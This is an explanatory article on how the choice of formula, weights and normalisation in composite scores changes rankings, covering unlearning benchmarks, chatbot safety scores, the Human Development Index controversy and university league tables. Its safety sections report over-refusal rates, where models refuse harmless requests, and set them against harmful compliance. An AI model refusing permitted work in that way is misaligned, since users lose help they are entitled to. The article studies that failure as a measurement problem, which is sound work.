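# Combining competing safety metrics into one score, and how the choice of formula changes the ranking

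## How several measurements become one score

A composite score combines several measurements, called components, into one number. Statisticians have built such scores for countries and universities for decades. The best known is probably the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and length of life. AI researchers now use composite scores to rank language models, the systems behind chatbots, by safety, and to rank methods that make a model forget part of what it has learned. In both cases, improving one component tends to worsen another, so the choice of formula can determine which model or method ranks first.

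Two hypothetical methods for making a model forget information show how different formulas can rank the same measurements differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, method A scores 0.95 for forgetting and 0.35 for the abilities the model retains, while method B scores 0.60 on both. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, ranks A first, with 0.65 to B's 0.60. The harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, ranks B first, with 0.60 to A's 0.51.

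### Why people want one number

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre, says that one score is easier to read than many separate indicators and attracts the attention of the press and, through the press, politicians. It also acknowledges that a composite score can hide a serious failing in one component. Some people, whom it calls "non-aggregators", would stop once they had a good set of indicators, because they consider any weighting of them arbitrary.

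Engineers have a more practical reason to use one score. They have to choose the settings of a method for making a model forget, such as how large a step each round of training takes. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared testing framework, gave each method 27 tuning trials and used a harmonic mean of two components to pick the best. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, keeps the saved version of each model with the highest average of forgetting and remaining ability. It cautions that its results may look too good because it reports the same two quantities it used for selection. A composite score used this way also determines which version of each system enters the ranking.

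### Why the components compete

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data or knowledge. Developers want it because training text contains private details, copyrighted books and hazardous instructions, and retraining from scratch costs too much. The goal is to remove the influence of one set of data, the forget set, while keeping the influence of another, the retain set. The ideal outcome is the retain model, a reference model trained without the forget set.

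*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes the usual way to score classifiers, which is to check that accuracy drops sharply on the forget set and stays high on the retain set. Benchmarks for language models broaden retain-set accuracy to model utility, meaning how well the model still performs on what it was not asked to forget. Many also measure privacy using membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data.

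These aims conflict within the model. GradDiff, one of the simplest methods that Dorna and colleagues tested, trains the model to make the correct answers in the forget set less probable and those in the retain set more probable at once. Both objectives change the same parameters, so where the two sets share vocabulary and facts, making correct answers less probable in the forget set can easily make them less probable in the retain set too.

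Two measures used in chatbot safety tests conflict with each other. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests to which a model gives unsafe content, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything has zero harmful compliance but is useless because it also refuses every harmless request.

The strength of the tradeoff between these two failures is less clear in real models than in this extreme case. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 134 models across eight benchmarks. Skill at refusing harmful requests, measured on two of those benchmarks, had a strong negative correlation (between −0.77 and −0.67) with skill at answering harmless requests that look harmful. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal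 and harmful compliance in 21 models whose parameters anyone can download.

The samples probably explain part of the gap. Several of the 21 models almost never complied with harmful requests, which leaves little variation to correlate, and one, Airavata, did badly on both measures. The results for harmful compliance also changed substantially depending on which model judged the responses. The larger study is the better guide to the general tendency, but in the smaller one Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, refusing 0.80% of harmless requests and complying unsafely with 0.16% of harmful ones.

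### Four choices

Anyone who builds a composite score makes four choices, whether or not they write them down.

A composite score depends on which benchmarks its designers include. Five of the eight benchmarks in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and only one tests over-refusal. Scores on two of the five, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlate at 0.89, so they largely measure the same thing. Suppose a developer makes a model stricter, and it gains 10 points on each of the five but loses 40 on the over-refusal test. If the other two scores stay the same, the plain average of all eight rises by 1.25 points. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues object to unweighted averages because a model can raise its safety score by refusing indiscriminately.

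Next comes normalisation, which puts the components on a common scale. The OECD manual lists nine methods, of which four matter most here:

- Ranking replaces each value with its place in the order and throws away the distances.
- Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, so extreme values keep a large effect.
- Min-max subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, so the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1. A component on which all the systems sit close together gets stretched.
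- Distance to a reference compares each value with a benchmark, such as a target or the leading country.

AI benchmarks often skip this step because their components are already percentages. Skipping it still affects how much each component counts, since one on which every system scores between 90% and 95% can hardly change the ranking.

The third choice is the weights. The OECD manual calls them value judgements, whatever method produces them, and points out that equal weights are still weights. When metrics are weighted equally, a group with more metrics gets a larger share of the total, even if nobody intended it. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how AI systems carry out long financial tasks, averages nine metrics equally. A language model judges six of them, so that group carries about 67% of the total. Balancing the groups changed the ranking little, swapping only two neighbours in the middle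 of the table. A component's stated weight also differs from its effective importance, which is how much it drives differences in the final score.

The last step is to combine the components with a formula. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be a system's normalised components and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ be weights that add up to 1.

- Weighted arithmetic mean: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ
- Weighted geometric mean: x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ
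- Weighted harmonic mean: 1 / (w₁/x₁ + w₂/x₂ + … + wₙ/xₙ)
- Minimum: the smallest of x₁, …, xₙ
- Threshold, then mean: exclude every system that falls below a set minimum on a chosen component, and average the rest

The harmonic mean is undefined when a component is zero, because the formula divides by each component. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) replaces any zero with a tiny positive number, so the composite score is nearly zero.

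These formulas differ in compensation, the extent to which a good result on one component makes up for a bad result on another. In an example from the OECD manual, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is 2.14 and the second's is 6.

### The same five models under five formulas

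The table below applies every formula, with equal weights, to five invented chatbots. Higher values are better throughout, and bold marks the winner in each scoring column. The threshold is a score of 0.50 for refusing harmful requests.

| Model | Answers harmless requests | Answers truthfully | Refuses harmful requests | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum | Threshold, then arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
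| C | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.20 | **0.710** | 0.571 | 0.424 | 0.20 | excluded |
| D | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.700 | **0.660** | 0.617 | 0.40 | excluded |
| E | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.650 | 0.645 | **0.640** | 0.55 | **0.650** |
| F | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | **0.60** | 0.600 |
| G | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.572 | 0.50 | 0.583 |

The first four formulas produce four different winners. C answers nearly everything, including four out of five harmful requests, and wins on the ordinary average. The threshold removes C, but the winner also depends on where the threshold is set. If it is 0.30 instead of 0.50, D stays in and wins.

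The ranking also depends on the weights and the normalization. If refusing harmful requests gets half the total weight and the other two components get a quarter each, the arithmetic mean drops C to fourth place, with D and E tied at 0.625. If the weights stay equal but min-max normalization is applied first, C, F and G each get a zero on the component where they have the worst result, so their harmonic means are zero. D then leads E by 0.62 to 0.39, although E won on the raw figures. F ties for last, even though none of its scores are low on the original scale.

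*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that no choice of positive weights can guarantee that a weighted average won't favour a system that completely fails a critical test. Suppose the weights sum to 1 and the critical component has weight w. A system that scores 0 on that component and 1 on all the others averages 1 − w, so it beats any system that has the same score on every component if that score is below 1 − w. With three equal weights, for example, it beats a system that scores 0.66 on everything. The paper proposes checking the critical requirement first and ranking only the systems that pass. That seems right where a real minimum exists, though someone still has to justify the number chosen.

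E dominates G, meaning that E is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. None of the five formulas can rank a dominated system above the system that dominates it, so G never finishes above E.

Checking for dominance first can shrink the argument. Al Hasan and Biswas give figures for five models on one benchmark:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
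| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen dominates Llama and Airavata, which leaves three candidates. Calculations made for this reference show that a weighted sum puts Falcon ahead of Qwen only if harmful compliance counts more than 54 times as much as over-refusal, and puts DeepSeek ahead only if over-refusal counts more than about 55 times as much as harmful compliance. Hardly anyone would choose weights that extreme, so in practice the choice of weights doesn't change Qwen's first place among these five.

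The invented table also exaggerates how often formulas disagree. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle very long texts, compares the formulas on 26 models. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 gets 70 from the arithmetic mean and 54 from the harmonic mean (calculated for this reference; the paper gives 50.6), yet switching between the two moved no model by more than three places. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which compares ways of prompting a model on moral judgement and safety combined, changing the formula shifted positions by one place at most. In *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a ranking of 42 small models that read images, some models moved by as many as ten places, though the overall order stayed similar. Formulas agree when systems that do well on one component also do well on the others. When components compete, that agreement is no longer assured, so results from ordinary ability tests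 are weak evidence that rankings based on unlearning and safety scores would be as stable.

### The trade-off rate

When a system loses a little on component 1, the trade-off rate is how much it must gain on component 2, per unit lost, to keep the same composite score. Economists call this the marginal rate of substitution. In the Human Development Index, it is the extra income that offsets one year less of life expectancy, as VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains.

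Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, derive the rate for a general formula I. Let ∂I/∂x₁ stand for how fast the score rises when component 1 alone rises. Losing one unit on component 1 changes the score by about −∂I/∂x₁, and gaining S units on component 2 changes it by S × ∂I/∂x₂. The two cancel when

S = (∂I/∂x₁) / (∂I/∂x₂).

In a weighted arithmetic mean, a one-point increase in a component raises the score by that component's weight. A one-point gain in the first component therefore offsets a loss of S = w₁/w₂ points in the second. This trade-off rate is the same at every level of either component, for excellent and terrible systems alike.

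For the geometric mean G, the speed for component 1 is w₁G/x₁, which gives

S = (w₁/w₂) × (x₂/x₁).

Under the geometric mean, the gain in component 2 needed to offset each unit of a small loss in component 1 is S = (w₁/w₂) × (x₂/x₁), so the lower component 1 already is, the larger that gain must be. The harmonic mean squares the last factor, giving S = (w₁/w₂) × (x₂/x₁)². *PRISM-VLM* describes the same effect, stating that a component's effective weight is proportional to the inverse square of its score. The minimum allows no exchange, so when the weakest component falls, no gain in another component can offset the loss.

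Model C scores 0.20 on refusing harmful requests and 0.98 on answering harmless ones. Under the arithmetic mean with equal weights, an equal gain on the second offsets a small loss on the first. Under the geometric mean, the gain must be 4.9 times as large as the loss, and under the harmonic mean, 24 times as large. C can gain at most 0.02 on harmless requests, so under the harmonic mean it could not offset a loss of even 0.001 on harmful ones.

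A geometric mean also gives a country more incentive to improve its weak indicators. In the OECD example, the country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 increases its geometric mean by 19% if it raises one of the 1s to 2, while the country with four scores of 6 gains 4% from a one-unit improvement. Under an arithmetic mean, both would gain the same amount.

Munda and Nardo argue that the weights in a weighted sum are exchange rates between components and so depend on units, although most people who set them believe they are expressing importance. In their example, a sustainability index, a loss of one percentage point of protected species trades against 100 million euros of national income. If income is measured per person instead, the same trade might be one point against 100 euros. The weight ratio then falls from 100 million to 100, even though nobody's view of how much protected species matter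 has changed. Normalisation does not solve this problem. If each country's income is expressed as a share of the highest, 100 million euros is 0.1% of the highest national income in their example, while 100 euros is about 0.3% of the highest income per person, so the weights still have to change. For weights that do express importance, they recommend rules that use only the order of the systems on each component, as ranked voting does.

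With a geometric mean, doubling every system's value on one component multiplies every composite score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses it for that reason to combine the energy that models use on seven tests. With a plain sum, one energy-intensive programming test accounted for 27–36% of the variation between configurations, while another test accounted for only 3–7%. With the geometric mean, each test accounted for between 9% and 20%. However, the ranking is only protected against multiplication, and min-max scaling also subtracts a value from each component, which can change the ranking.

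In *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, Decancq and Lugo argue that index makers should consider the resulting trade-offs when they set weights. Those trade-offs also depend on the normalisation and the combining formula. If a safety score is an equal-weight average of two percentages, helping with one more harmful request in a hundred lowers the score exactly as much as refusing one more harmless request in a hundred. Some evaluators may believe these errors are equally bad, but they should at least have to say so.

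### When the ideal is a target

All the formulas so far assume that a higher measurement is better. For some unlearning measurements, however, the aim is to match the retain model's value, and it is possible to overshoot it.

Dorna and colleagues score forgetting from 0 to 1, with higher values for less remaining knowledge. Their retain model, which never saw the forget set, scores 0.31 because it can still guess the usual shape of an answer, which the metrics count as remaining knowledge. GradDiff scores 0.97. This is over-unlearning, which means suppressing the forgotten material more than a model that never saw it would, or damaging other knowledge along with it. Any formula that rises with the forgetting score gives GradDiff far more credit for forgetting than the retain model, even though the retain model is the ideal.

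Overshooting also harms privacy, because a model that does conspicuously badly on certain texts reveals that somebody tried to remove them. A membership inference attack assigns each text a score, and its success is often reported as an AUC, the probability that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance. An AUC of 0 reveals as much as an AUC of 1, since the attacker can simply reverse the test.

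The fix is to convert the component into closeness to its target before combining it with others. *Open-MMUnlearning* does this for one component, scoring an AUC of 0.5 as 1 and an AUC of 0 or 1 as 0. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a partial fix. It divides the distance a metric has moved from the original model by the distance between the original and the retain model, and caps the result at 1. If the original is at 0 and the retain model at 0.31, models at 0.31 and 0.97 both score 1, because the cap stops rewarding overshoot but doesn't penalise it. The formula also ignores direction, so a metric that moved the wrong way would earn credit. The paper does report a separate privacy measure with an ideal of zero, where positive values suggest over-unlearning and negative values suggest too little unlearning.

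Measuring closeness to the retain model requires training that model, which unlearning is meant to avoid. Dorna and colleagues considered it impractical to tune methods on privacy components that need a retain model. They chose each method's settings using only forgetting and utility, both scored so that higher is better, and compared methods with the retain model only for the final ranking.

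## The Human Development Index: from an arithmetic to a geometric mean

In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) kept the three dimensions of its Human Development Index but changed the formula that combines them from an arithmetic to a geometric mean. It wanted to stop high income from making up for poor health point for point. Within weeks the World Bank's research director, Martin Ravallion, objected that the new formula put the value of a year of life in Zimbabwe at about fifty cents.

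The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq, Amartya Sen and others created the index in 1990 because they were dissatisfied with income per head as the standard measure of development. Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, connect it to Sen's idea of capabilities, the kinds of life a person is free to choose between. At the time, Jeni Klugman directed the UNDP office that produces the index, and Milorad Kovacevic was its head of statistics.

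Small differences in the index matter because it moves slowly. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, the global figure rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020.

### How the index works

The index uses four indicators. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give a fixed minimum and maximum for each:

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum |
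|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Expected years of schooling, for a child starting school | 0 | 18 |
| Mean years of schooling, for adults | 0 | 15 |
| National income per head, at 2021 prices and purchasing power | $100 | $75,000 |

UNDP applies min-max normalisation with these fixed bounds, so a country's index doesn't change when the best or worst country in the table does.

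The HDI uses the logarithm of income because UNDP assumes that each extra dollar expands people's capabilities less than the one before. Doubling income adds about 0.105 to the income index whether a country starts at $1,000 or $10,000.

UNDP combines the two schooling figures into one education index. In 2010 it used a geometric mean for this too, but it now uses an arithmetic mean, which lets children's schooling fully offset adults' lack of it. UNDP considers this reasonable because many developing countries have adults with little schooling and are working hard to get every child into school.

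India is a convenient example because it has just reached 0.700, the line at which UNDP's "high human development" group begins. Open Magazine's *What Does India's New HDI Status Mean?* (2026) gives the figures for 2025: life expectancy of 72.5 years, 13 expected and 7.3 mean years of schooling, and income of $10,332 per head. With the bounds above, the three indices are:

- Health: (72.5 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.808
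- Education: (13/18 + 7.3/15) / 2 = 0.604
- Income: (ln 10,332 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100) = 0.701

The arithmetic mean of these is 0.704. The geometric mean is 0.699, which matches the published 0.700 apart from rounding in the inputs. The next table compares the two means for the two countries in UNDP's worked examples, using 2023 data. The arithmetic means, like India's figures, were calculated for this report.

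| Country | Health | Education | Income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.808 | 0.604 | 0.701 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Nepal | 0.775 | 0.534 | 0.582 | 0.630 | 0.622 |
| Benin | 0.628 | 0.396 | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.515 |

India has the most even results of the three and loses the least from the geometric mean, but its loss of 0.005 is still five times the world's progress in 2025. The old mean would not necessarily have put India in the high group sooner, because UNDP set the dividing lines by applying the index formula to typical values from 2004 to 2013. A different formula would have moved those lines too.

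### Why UNDP changed it, and what happened to the rankings

Klugman and Kovacevic argue that under the arithmetic mean, the priority a dimension received did not depend on how well a country was already doing on it. Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research in the same UNDP office, gives an example in *What the New Human Development Index tells us about Africa* (2010). A country that has just been through an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health than before, but the old formula ruled that out.

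Klugman and Kovacevic also wanted to allow some compensation between dimensions. Education or money can help a disabled person communicate, for example, but schooling is of little use to someone who is starving. They saw the geometric mean as a compromise between the arithmetic mean and a rule that counts only the weakest dimension.

Many other formulas would also have been compromises. They preferred the geometric mean because its rankings don't depend on the scale of each component. That protects the rankings against changes in the maximums, but not in the minimums. If a country is at the minimum on any dimension, its score is zero. Klugman and Kovacevic therefore interpret the minimums as subsistence levels, below which they wouldn't expect a society to survive.

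UNDP replaced the income and schooling indicators in 2010, the same year it changed the formula, so comparing the 2009 and 2010 rankings can't show how far the formula alone moved countries. Rodríguez isolated the formula's effect on the score of sub-Saharan Africa, which averaged 62.3% of the world figure under the geometric mean and would have averaged 64.1% under the arithmetic mean. Ravallion, who also held the data constant, found sizeable falls for countries with low scores. Both findings can be right, because a regional average can hide larger falls in the countries nearest the minimums.

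Scores can fall a long way without many countries changing rank. Zambrano (2011), in *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index*, compared the 2010 ranking with rankings from alternatives that Ravallion had proposed and found considerable agreement. This suggests that the order is fairly stable, though the comparison did not include the old arithmetic mean.

### The price of a year of life

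*Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2010) argues that the new formula greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users wouldn't notice. Because income is one of the index's components, the trade-off between longevity and income can be expressed as a dollar price for a year of life.

Let L be life expectancy and Y income per head, with minimums L₀ and Y₀ and maximums L₁ and Y₁. Under the arithmetic mean, one more year of life raises the index by 1 / [3(L₁ − L₀)], and one more dollar raises it by about 1 / [3Y × ln(Y₁/Y₀)]. Dividing the first by the second gives the price of a year:

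Old price = Y × ln(Y₁/Y₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

With today's bounds this is 10.2% of income in every country below the income maximum. The geometric mean multiplies the old price by the income index divided by the health index. The maximums cancel, which leaves

New price = Y × ln(Y/Y₀) / (L − L₀)

Switching to the geometric mean lowered the implied price of a year of life wherever a country's income index was below its health index, as it usually was. Ravallion's VoxEU article reports that the price fell in all but eight of the 169 countries in the 2010 index.

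For India, the old price would be $1,052 and the new one is $913, or 8.8% of income. Nepal's falls from $481 to $362 and Benin's from $388 to $339. Differences this small would have been unlikely to cause a dispute. The prices are rates for small changes, calculated for this reference. To offset the loss of a whole year, India would need about $970.

Ravallion's figures for 2010 are far more extreme. A year of life was worth $0.51 in Zimbabwe, less than 0.3% of income per head, and $5.51 in Liberia, or 1.7%. In the richest countries it was worth about $9,000, or around a tenth of income per head. The value in the richest country was more than 17,000 times that in the poorest, while its income per head was 460 times as high.

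Two simplified countries show where the gap comes from. The poor one has an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47 years, roughly Zimbabwe's position in the 2010 data. The rich one has an income of $80,000 and a life expectancy of 76 years, close to Qatar's figures. The calculations, made for this reference, use the 2010 bounds that Klugman and Kovacevic list, including a minimum income of $163, except in the last row, where the minimum is $100.

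| Formula | Price of a year, poor country | Price of a year, rich country | Rich price divided by poor price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $18.10 | $8,225 | 455 |
| Geometric mean | $0.50 | $8,850 | 17,700 |
| Geometric mean, income minimum $100 | $3.69 | $9,550 | 2,600 |

Switching to the geometric mean barely changed the implied price of a year of life expectancy in the rich country, but cut it by a factor of 36 in the poor one. If life expectancy in the poor country fell by ten years, income would have to nearly triple to keep the index unchanged under the arithmetic mean, but grow by only 4.6% under the geometric mean.

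The geometric mean was meant to limit compensation, but it gives so much weight to gains in the weakest dimension that a small gain there can offset a large loss elsewhere. In the poor country, the weakest dimension is income.

### The defence

Rodríguez replied that Ravallion and other critics were misreading the numbers. He wrote that the index measures capabilities and is not a utility function or a social welfare function, the formulas economists use to describe how well off people or societies are. Income contributes to capabilities by paying for food, shelter and clothing, and adds very little once people have them. On this reading, the 17,000-fold gap reflects how little an extra dollar does for capabilities in a rich country, and is not a measure of what anyone's life is worth.

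That explains only part of the gap. The old index also used the logarithm, which makes an extra dollar count for less in rich countries and produces the factor of 455 in the first row of the table. The geometric mean multiplied the gap by a further 39, almost entirely by lowering the price in the poor country. *The human development index*, Ravallion's later reply to Klugman, Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, also distinguishes the undesirable features that the new index inherited from those it introduced.

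A better defence of the low price in poor countries is that people who can barely feed themselves may well need more income above all, so a formula that gives income priority does what UNDP intended. Rodríguez's epidemic example also holds up. If India's life expectancy dropped from 72.5 to 60 with income unchanged, the price of a year of life would rise from $913 to about $1,200 under the geometric mean, but stay at $1,052 under the arithmetic mean.

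But the subsistence argument depends on a reliable income minimum, and the HDI's minimum is uncertain. UNDP justifies the current $100 by noting that official data miss a lot of subsistence and nonmarket production in economies near the minimum. Recorded income therefore understates living standards most where the formula is most sensitive to income. Lowering the minimum from $163 to $100 makes a year of life in the simplified poor country seven times as valuable. With an assumed education index of 0.5, the change also raises the country's geometric mean from 0.136 to 0.259, but its arithmetic mean only from 0.313 to 0.336.

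The same sensitivity weakens Ravallion's figure of a 17,000-fold gap. Zimbabwe's income was just above the minimum, and without Zimbabwe the gap shrinks to roughly 1,600-fold, between Liberia and the richest countries. The pattern remains, since Liberia's price was still a much smaller share of its income than the price in rich countries was of theirs.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, has the stronger argument on whether trade-offs can be discussed at all. He points out that UNDP had itself rejected the old formula for assuming constant trade-offs, so it can't call it a mistake to calculate the new formula's trade-offs. The objection also doesn't depend on calling the rate at which the index trades income for life expectancy a price or a value. If a policy in Zimbabwe had raised income by 52 cents per head and shortened the average life by a year, the index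 would have recorded an improvement in human development, and anyone who thinks that wrong is objecting to the index.

Rodríguez has a stronger argument about what should replace it. Ravallion had suggested Satya Chakravarty's generalisation of the old index, which also limits how far a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. Rodríguez noted that this version drops the special treatment of income and complained that Ravallion gave no ethical reason for dropping it. Zambrano later concluded, in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs and the Human Development Index has more sensible rankings. UNDP still cites Sudhir Anand's work with Sen for its use of the logarithm, but Anand's *Recasting Human Development Measures* (2018) calls Ravallion's criticism "compelling".

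### Trade-offs that are harder to see

The index still makes trade-offs between its components under the geometric mean, but they are harder to calculate. Under the old formula, an extra year of life expectancy was worth the same share of income in every country below the income maximum, so one calculation was enough. Now that share varies with each country's income and life expectancy. Ravallion remarked in 2011 that the Human Development Reports had never explicitly discussed the trade-off rates built into their index.

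UNDP stops counting income above $75,000 per head, a level that nine countries, including Norway and Singapore, exceeded in 2023. In those countries, no amount of extra income can offset a fall in the health index. In a country just below the limit with a life expectancy of 83, an extra year of life is worth about $7,900 of income per head in the index (calculated for this reference). The jump at $75,000 is a side effect of the limit and probably doesn't reflect what anyone at UNDP believes about the value of a year of life.

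The stated weights do not show any of this, because health, education and income each counted for one third before 2010 and still do.

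## University league tables and the Technology Achievement Index: what a weight does

Stated weights can also mislead readers about which components separate countries. In 2009, the last year of the arithmetic mean, the Human Development Index gave life expectancy a weight of one third and school enrolment a weight of one ninth. But Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, found that the two components mattered almost equally. Holding life expectancy fixed would have removed an average of 80% of the variation in the index, compared with 81% for enrolment.

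These percentages overlap because countries where people live longer also tend to have more young people in education. The correlations between pairs of the index's four components were all between 0.70 and 0.81. Paruolo and colleagues write that in such cases the weights are "little more than cosmetic".

### Effective importance

Paruolo and colleagues measure effective importance with the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. Suppose we group countries by their value on component xᵢ and work out the average composite score y in each group. If those averages differ a lot, xᵢ does much to determine the score. The correlation ratio is the variance of the group averages divided by the variance of all the scores, where variance is the square of the standard deviation:

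Sᵢ = V[E(y | xᵢ)] / V(y)

The result lies between 0 and 1. Few countries share the same value, so the researchers estimate the averages by fitting a smooth curve. If the curve is a straight line, Sᵢ is the squared correlation between the component and the composite score.

The simplest case is a weighted arithmetic mean of uncorrelated components. If σᵢ² is the variance of component i, then

Sᵢ = wᵢ²σᵢ² / (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + wₙ²σₙ²)

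Importance is therefore proportional to the weight squared times the variance.

Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who rates staff by the plain average of their publications, teaching and administrative work. If publications have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1, and none of them are correlated, publications have an importance of 7/9 and the others 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for the other two, but its own formula gives 1/9.)

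Standardising the components gives them equal variances but doesn't change their correlations. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and publications correlate with neither, publications have an importance of 0.23, while teaching and administration each have an importance of 0.66. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

The Sustainable Society Index gave "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" the same weight, two sevenths each. Holding the first constant would have removed about two thirds of the variation in the index, while holding the second constant would have removed less than a tenth. Paruolo and colleagues attribute this difference to negative correlations between the index's components.

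Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found correlations of around −0.7, so safety scores may resemble the Technology Achievement Index more than the Human Development Index. Suppose two components have equal weights and a correlation of −0.7, and the first has twice the standard deviation of the second. The composite score then correlates at 0.88 with the first component and −0.27 with the second. Models that do better on the second component tend to rank lower, even though the formula gives it equal weight.

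The correlation ratio doesn't show this because it is never negative, and it gives the second component an importance of 0.07. An older measure, which Stanley and Wang proposed in 1968, divides the covariance between wᵢxᵢ and the composite score by the variance of the score. It gives 1.18 for the first component and −0.18 for the second. Paruolo and colleagues reject this measure because a negative number can't be a share of variance. That's true, but the minus sign is useful information when components compete.

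### Two university rankings

The same researchers examined the 2008 university rankings from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Times Higher Education Supplement. In *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo rescale the importances to add up to about 100%, so readers can compare them with the stated weights.

| Ranking | Component | Stated weight | Effective importance |
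|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Alumni with Nobel Prizes or Fields Medals | 10% | 15% |
| Shanghai | Staff with Nobel Prizes or Fields Medals | 20% | 16% |
| Shanghai | Highly cited researchers | 20% | 19% |
| Shanghai | Articles in *Nature* and *Science* | 20% | 19% |
| Shanghai | Articles in citation indexes | 20% | 15% |
| Shanghai | Performance relative to size | 10% | 16% |
| Times | Academics' opinion | 40% | 36% |
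| Times | Citations per member of staff | 20% | 17% |
| Times | Employers' opinion | 10% | 24% |
| Times | International staff | 5% | 5% |
| Times | International students | 5% | 7% |
| Times | Staff per student | 20% | 9% |

The Shanghai ranking gives each component one of two weights, but all the components end up with an importance between 15% and 19%. Their average correlation is 0.68, so most of them favour the same universities. In the Times ranking, the importance of employers' opinion is more than twice its stated weight. The importance of the number of staff per student, which is meant to capture teaching, is less than half its stated weight. Saltelli and colleagues conclude that the Times ranking relies on its two opinion surveys more than the weights imply.

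That conclusion depends on the measure. The correlation ratio grows with the square of the weight, so two uncorrelated components with equal variances and weights of 40% and 10% would have importances in a ratio of 16 to 1. Plain correlations would be proportional to the weights in that case, so they are a fairer comparison. Using correlations from the linear estimates of Paruolo and colleagues, rescaled for this reference, employers' opinion gets 20% and staff per student 13%. These two mismatches remain, but the two surveys together get 47%, slightly less than their stated 50%.

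Low effective importance isn't always a fault. If every chatbot in a ranking refuses 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, the refusal rate can't separate them, so its effective importance is close to zero. But its weight still determines how far a new chatbot's score would fall if it answered such requests.

### Why new weights often don't help

Paruolo and colleagues also looked for weights that would give each component its intended importance in five indices. In four of them, including both university rankings, at least one weight would have to be negative, so a better score on that component would lower the total.

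If two standardised components have a correlation of 0.74, the average in the 2009 Human Development Index, no non-negative weights can make the second only a third as important as the first. When the second has a weight of zero, the composite score equals the first component, but the second still has a squared correlation of 0.55 with the score, which makes it 55% as important as the first. Any positive weight would raise that percentage.

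The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, where "sustainable world" would need a weight of 0.41 and "sustainable use of resources" only 0.16 for them to be equally important. Paruolo and colleagues suggest that designers might do better not to combine components with strong trade-offs.

### Importance or trade-off rate

Variance is only one way to define importance. Munda and Nardo use "importance" to mean a judgement that doesn't depend on units, such as the view that protected species matter more than national income. They showed that the weights in a sum, by contrast, have to change with the units.

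Designers often ask experts how important each component is and then use the answers as weights in a sum. The European Commission's research centre did this for the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations index of how well countries create and spread technology and build technical skills. According to *Creating composite indicators with DEA and robustness analysis* (Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues, 2006), the centre asked 21 people to divide a budget of points between the index's eight components, giving a component more points "the more important this indicator is".

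A consistent method would be to ask evaluators about trade-offs. An evaluator considers two chatbots that differ on only two components, and adjusts one result until both chatbots seem equally good. Suppose one percentage point on refusing harmful requests is worth four points on answering harmless ones, or two on truthfulness. Since the weights must add up to 1, they are 0.57 for refusing harmful requests, 0.14 for answering harmless ones and 0.29 for truthfulness. With n components, the evaluator has to make n − 1 such judgements. Munda and Nardo admit that this is much harder than rating importance, and say that the method doesn't work if the measurements are uncertain.

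Their objection is a little too strong when a component has fixed bounds. Its weight then expresses how much a move from the bottom of the scale to the top is worth, compared with the same move on other components. People might reasonably call that importance, but they need to know the bounds to judge it.

Munda and Nardo require a non-compensatory rule if weights are to express importance. Under such a rule, a large win on one component makes up for no more losses on other components than a small win does.

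### Comparing countries in pairs

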